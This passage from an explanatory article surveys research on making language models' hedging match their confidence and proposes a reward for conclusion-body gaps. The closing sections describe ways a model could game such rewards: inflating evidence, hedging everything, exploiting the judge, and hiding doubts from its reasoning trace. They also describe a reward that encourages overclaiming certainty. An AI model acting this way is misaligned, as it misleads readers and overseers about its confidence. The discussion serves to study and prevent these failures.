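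OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty when that uncertainty would or should change what the user does. By default, the model should express uncertainty in ordinary words instead of percentages. The 2025 versions also rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

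A ranking alone isn't enough to determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much each outcome is worth. If the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −1, the model should answer firmly when its chance of being right is above 62.5%, hedge when it is between about 42% and 62.5%, and otherwise decline. The ranking also depends on whether the answer is right, so the school report's last sentence would rank highest if later research happened to confirm it. The constitution's rule about reasoning and response comes closer to requiring that conclusions match their support, but neither document includes a way to measure that match.

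### Prompting

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. In MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues had one model write system prompts for another. The most effective prompts described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. The researchers generated 20 prompts of this kind, so the results don't depend on a single wording. The table gives average cMFG scores on PopQA for the prompts written by GPT-4o.

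| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | Hedging examples only | Hedging examples and self-awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The hedging examples alone produced between about half and four-fifths of the gain, although Liu and colleagues call the language about self-awareness crucial. The best score was 0.75, which a model would be expected to get by calling every answer "about even". Still, people chose the new answers over answers to the simple request 83% of the time.

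Twelve other prompting strategies helped less, and none raised a model's average score by more than 0.08. One asked the model to revise its first answer, as a report-writing system does when it ends with an instruction to check the conclusion. This helped Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, made almost no difference to two Llama models, and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 0.58 to 0.53.

A prompt designed for calibration can also make wording less faithful. Fact-and-Reflection, which aims to match confidence to accuracy, asks a model to give relevant facts and reflect before stating its confidence. With this method, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21. That is far below the 0.5 that a model would get by always sounding certain, so empty confidence bins may explain part of the drop.

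The gains from MetaFaith did not carry over to reasoning models. Gani and colleagues simply asked these models to express uncertainty, with and without a MetaFaith prompt. Accuracy rose, most clearly with the MetaFaith prompt, but faithfulness hardly changed under any of their three estimates of internal confidence. They suggest that a reasoning model's style, accuracy and confidence can each change without the others. But they scored the reasoning traces, so the prompts may still have made the final answers, which users read, more faithful.

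For a report, instructions about evidence are probably more useful than instructions about self-awareness. *Scientific Agents* (2026) includes a system prompt that reserves "demonstrates" for cases where the researcher has ruled out the alternatives, and "suggests" for indirect evidence. The prompt also requires an uncertainty and a denominator with every number, and reports that leave readers correctly informed whichever paragraph they stop after. The original school report does not meet this last requirement, because its conclusion misinforms anyone who reads nothing else. An editor can check rules like these against the finished text without knowing anything about the model's internal state.

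### Editing after writing

A second program can correct the text after the model finishes writing it. Xu tried this on biographies, using the labels an LLM judge had given each sentence of the reasoning trace. The first filter removed facts that no sentence in the trace supported. The next removed facts based only on speculation, and a stricter one removed those based on low-certainty reasoning. The program could also add high-certainty facts from the trace that the biography had left out.

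Filtering could make the biographies more accurate but less complete. Xu doesn't give the size of either effect, but a hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Suppose 28 of a biography's 40 facts are correct, and the filter removes 7 wrong facts and 5 correct ones. Accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, but the number of correct facts falls from 28 to 23.

In an analytical report, the same filter could make overstatement worse. The school report's third finding came with the remark that the volunteer schools "probably differed from the rest". That remark is a low-certainty statement, so a strict filter might delete it and keep the finding of higher test scores, which would leave readers with one less reason to doubt the conclusion.

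Rewording avoids this problem because it keeps the claim and changes its strength. The editor in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* receives a finished answer and a list of hedging expressions, each with a distribution showing how confident it sounds. It is instructed to preserve the meaning and adjust only the tone. An editor could fix an overstated conclusion by choosing expressions that match the warranted confidence. At a confidence of 0.64, "Later starts improve attendance" would become something like "Later starts probably improve attendance". The editor would also need permission to restore limits on the claim's scope, which an instruction to change only the tone might forbid.

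In the survey on generic statements by Peters and colleagues, many participants found the hedge "might" vague and preferred "the study suggests", which they saw as a balance between confidence and caution. That phrase suits a conclusion based on one trial, but it fits less well when a conclusion combines several studies, since no single study suggests the combined result.

### Fine-tuning on matched hedges

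Fine-tuning can teach a model to write the hedges itself, so an editor doesn't have to run on every new answer. For *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) made training examples from the model's own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often the other samples contradicted each one. They then used a table to convert the resulting confidence into a phrase, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90. In one version, another model worked the phrase into the answer, and in the other, a template added it as a separate sentence at the end.

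This procedure needs no correct answers, because it teaches the model only to report how much its answers vary. The table gives cMFG scores on PopQA.

| Model | Original | Asked to express uncertainty | Fine-tuned, hedge woven in | Fine-tuned, hedge at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

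The two OLMo models with woven-in hedges scored slightly above 0.75, the score a model would get by always saying "about even". OLMo 2 13B did nearly as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points on any of the three sets.

The conversion table turns a confidence of 0.1 or less into "impossible", so a model that gives a different director each time it is asked learns to name one and call that answer impossible. Of OLMo 2 13B's PopQA answers with woven-in hedges, 34% used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible". The accuracy figures don't show this problem because the scoring counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as correct if he did. "I don't know, but one possibility is Woody Allen" would serve a user better.

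Eikema and colleagues also examined the questions where fine-tuning made the wording less faithful. When hedges were woven into the answers, the largest losses in faithfulness came on questions where the model had been confident before fine-tuning and hedged too much afterward. They tested only short answers, and they warn that a model can still be confidently wrong.

### Rewarding text that informs a reader

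Reinforcement learning can reward a whole text for its effects, including what readers conclude from it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used this idea to train Llama 2 7B, a small, now old model. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts.

The model first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model merged them into one summary. The summary expressed more confidence in a claim that appeared in 90% of the paragraphs than in one that appeared in 5%. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught the model to express doubt in prose.

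The reinforcement learning stage then worked as follows:

1. A program turns a trivia question into a request for a paragraph about its topic.
2. The model writes the paragraph.
3. A simulated reader, itself a small language model, lists the possible answers to the question and gives each a probability based on the paragraph.
4. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

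The reward is −0.22 if the reader assigns the correct answer a probability of 80%, −1.61 at 20%, and −4.61 at 1%. A paragraph that confidently names the wrong answer therefore receives a much lower reward than one that names two candidates and says which is more likely.

People and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from this model's paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be correct, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The improvement also appeared on science questions and in biographies of 500 people, though the model was trained on neither.

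One biography, though, ends much as the school report does. Writing about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model gave a 75% chance that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and a 50% chance that he had designed cars for three others. It added that the details of his career were unclear, then wrote that it was "certain" of his "profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. That claim may well be true, but such uncertain details are weak support for certainty about it. The scoring left out subjective claims, which may have included this one.

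A reader-based reward could in principle correct endings that are firmer than their support, because a last sentence that misled the simulated reader would lower the reward. But it requires questions with known answers, and many of the questions people order reports on do not have them yet.

### Penalizing misplaced confidence

Rewarding a model only for right answers encourages guessing, so *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also scores the model's confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0.

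Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when right and 0 − 0.6² = −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 1.0, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20.

| Stated confidence | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average reward with Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
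| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability as *q*, the average reward simplifies to *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

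Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would cause a similar problem, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

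*DualStake* (2026) uses a reward that looks similar but can create quite different incentives. It trains deep research agents to state confidence in both their evidence and their answer. The agent gains an amount equal to its confidence if the answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. With a 60% chance of being right, the agent's expected reward under this basic formula is 0.12 if it states 0.6 and 0.20 if it states 1.0. It therefore does best by claiming certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The version used in training also clips the reward, which may weaken this incentive.

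Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of evidence. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The last two columns of the table show averages across six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
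| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After right-or-wrong training, the calibration error on the main task equaled the share of wrong answers, 37%, as expected if the model states nearly 100% confidence every time. The Brier penalty almost eliminated this error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

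Training with the penalty reduced the error much more than prompting did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, where the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. A version for mathematics that was first trained on examples of uncertainty analysis was the best calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version trained without those examples.

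### Why a correct number is not enough

Damani and colleagues' model writes its confidence in a separate field, and the reward depends only on the answer and that number. If the model correctly puts its confidence at 0.6, it gets the same reward whether its report ends with "Later starts improve attendance" or "Later starts may improve attendance". A school board might never see the field, and the reader experiments suggest that the board would rely heavily on the version without "may".

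Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to add a confidence score after every statement in a long answer, so a reader can see which statements are doubtful. But a statement with a low score can still have no hedge, and someone who copies it into a presentation may leave out the score.

A stated probability can match the prose and still be higher than the body of the report supports, because the Brier penalty lets the model use knowledge it leaves out.

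### Metacognitive feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues first trained models to give each sentence a confidence score that matches agreement among repeated samples. A separate model then rewrote the sentences with hedges to fit the scores. Because the stages are separate, a developer can change the style of the hedges for a different audience without repeating the training.

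The training compares several attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The new element is that the model also predicts how well its scores match its internal confidence. If an attempt's scores are more faithful than average, the method multiplies that advantage by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is 1 minus the squared error of the prediction.

Suppose an attempt beats the average by 0.20 and half its scores match. If the model predicted that half would match, *Z* is 1 and the advantage becomes 0.40. If it predicted 90%, *Z* is 0.84 and the advantage becomes 0.37. These values are close, so some of the benefit may come from the extra weight on faithful attempts rather than from the model's judgment of itself.

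The table shows average cMFG\* scores over ten data sets. The models trained with reinforcement learning saw questions from only one of them.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on matched hedges | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning, no metacognitive feedback | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |
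| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The small trained models matched their wording to their confidence better than two much larger models given a MetaFaith prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61). Neither trained model lost accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on matched hedges lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 55% to 38%. The paper's headline gain of 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning is for Qwen3 8B, which did worse with ordinary reinforcement learning than with no training. The gain for Llama was 9%.

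Human raters preferred the rewritten hedges to those from the earlier fine-tuning method about 96% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. The raters did not judge whether a conclusion followed from evidence. A model trained this way would still write "Later starts improve attendance" after three weak findings if it reached that conclusion in every sample.

### A reward for the gap itself

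A limited search found no study that trains a model on the gap between a report's conclusion and its body, so the reward described here is a proposal. It uses the decisiveness of the conclusion, *D*, and the confidence that the body warrants, *W*:

R = Q − λ(D − W)²

*Q* is a score for everything else that makes a report good, such as accuracy, coverage and a useful answer. The weight λ determines how much the gap matters. Separate judges estimate *D* and *W*, as described earlier. If a report has several conclusions, the penalty is the average of their squared gaps. Unlike the Brier penalty, it doesn't require a known correct answer, so developers could use it on open questions.

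In the worked example with the Danish and Norwegian trials, the attendance conclusion has a decisiveness of 0.95 and a warranted confidence of 0.64. The squared gap is 0.31², or 0.096. Adding "probably" would lower decisiveness to about 0.70 and the squared gap to 0.004.

The weight λ has to be large enough to outweigh any preference for firm endings in *Q*. If graders scored the flat conclusion 0.05 higher than one that matched the evidence exactly, λ would have to be above 0.05 / 0.096, or about 0.52. Developers could first measure that preference with the test of different endings suggested earlier.

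Equal penalties for overstatement and understatement are the better starting point, even though overconfidence did more lasting harm to readers' decisions in the trivia game. When the judge is unreliable, penalizing overstatement more can teach the model to understate. Suppose *W* is really 0.7, and the judge estimates 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half. With equal penalties, the model's expected penalty is lowest at a decisiveness of 0.7. If overstatement is penalized twice as heavily, the expected penalty is lowest at 0.63. Reporting the signed average separately shows any drift in either direction.

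The hardest part is estimating *W*. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a simulator calculates exactly what an agent should believe given the evidence it has seen. The reward depends on how well the agent's action and stated belief match that calculation. In one example, answering before the evidence was sufficient earned −7.42, while gathering evidence for one step too many reduced the reward only by a small time discount. Developers could begin similarly, with artificial reports whose findings have known likelihood ratios and dependencies. *W* would then be exact, and the model could learn the basic skill before training moved to real reports, where a fallible judge would estimate *W*.

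*Thomson* (2026) describes a training reward for deep research, part of which is useful for real reports. The reward checks claims against a body of evidence. If a claim has no evidence of its own, the system looks for other claims in the report that it follows from and links it to them. A judge could use these links to see which findings a conclusion depends on, but would still have to estimate how strongly they support it, because a claim can follow loosely from others and still be stated too strongly.

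### How the reward could fail

A model can close the gap between a report's conclusion and its body by changing either one. The original report in the table uses the same figures as the example in the section on audits. Other rows show what a model might learn to write.

| Report | Sources warrant | Body warrants | Conclusion's decisiveness | Conclusion minus body | Body minus sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
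| Original | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Honest correction | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everything hedged | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Body inflated | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | +0.35 |
| Strong evidence, weak conclusion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.00 |

The proposed reward gives the honest correction, the fully hedged report and the inflated one the same perfect score for consistency.

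Hedging everything is the easiest habit for a model to learn, because "may" is nearly always defensible. Within a single report, comparing the body with the sources reveals this habit. Across many reports, the shuffling test described earlier can show whether the model uses the same level of caution for everything.

The formula penalizes a weak conclusion after strong evidence, unless developers count only overstatement. But the model could avoid the penalty by answering an easier question. For example, "School hours can affect pupils" is almost certain, so stating it firmly creates no gap, but the board learns nothing from it. Something similar may have happened with Band and colleagues' biographies, where the researchers attribute part of a gain in accuracy to less precise claims. To prevent this, developers should set the question before training and have *Q* measure whether the conclusion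 answers it. The test set should also include reports with overwhelming evidence, where only a firm conclusion is right. *Thomson* includes another partial safeguard. It rewards the share of sentences that matter to the advice, which would discourage padding with safe but empty claims.

Inflating the body is more dangerous because the report then looks consistent to any reader who doesn't open the sources. The model might change "may have raised" to "raised", or leave out that the schools had volunteered. One defense is to have an earlier version of the model write the body and to reward the model in training only for the conclusion, so it can't inflate the body. If developers want to train on whole reports, they should add a second penalty for the gap between the body and its sources. The pipeline by Singha Roy and colleagues could help, since it reconstructs the full text of the cited documents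 and extracts the findings that support each claim. The check also has to search the sources for limits that the body omits, because verifying the claims in the body won't reveal a missing caveat.

The reasoning trace often contains doubts that the report leaves out, so developers may want to include it when they estimate *W*. But the model could then earn more reward by no longer writing its doubts down. Existing rewards for agreement between reasoning and answer carry a similar risk. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a judge gives up to 0.4 points out of 1 for an answer whose logic follows entirely from the reasoning. A trace that asserts whatever the answer needs could do well on that criterion. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) points out that a model's own answer is likely after a trace that favors it, whether or not the answer is correct, so rewarding that likelihood would also reward confident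 mistakes. Its method instead scores the trace against the known correct answer, but an open-ended report has no such answer.

The safest course is to leave the reasoning trace out of the reward and use it only for audits. An auditor could sample several answers to each question before and after training, and measure how often the traces express doubt and how often the answers to a question disagree. If the share of traces expressing doubt fell from 40% to 10% while the answers disagreed as often as before, training would have removed expressions of doubt without reducing the model's uncertainty.

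The model could learn to exploit the judge, perhaps by using a phrase that the judge scores as cautious but people read as firm. Band and colleagues limited this kind of problem by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. Developers should also test the trained model with a judge from another company and with human readers.

Researchers could test the reward before training on it. For each of 200 fixed report bodies, a model would write eight conclusions, and the judges would pick the one with the highest reward score. People who had not seen the scores would judge whether it matched the evidence better than a conclusion picked at random from the same eight. If the chosen conclusions did no better, training on the reward would only teach the model to get high scores from the judges.
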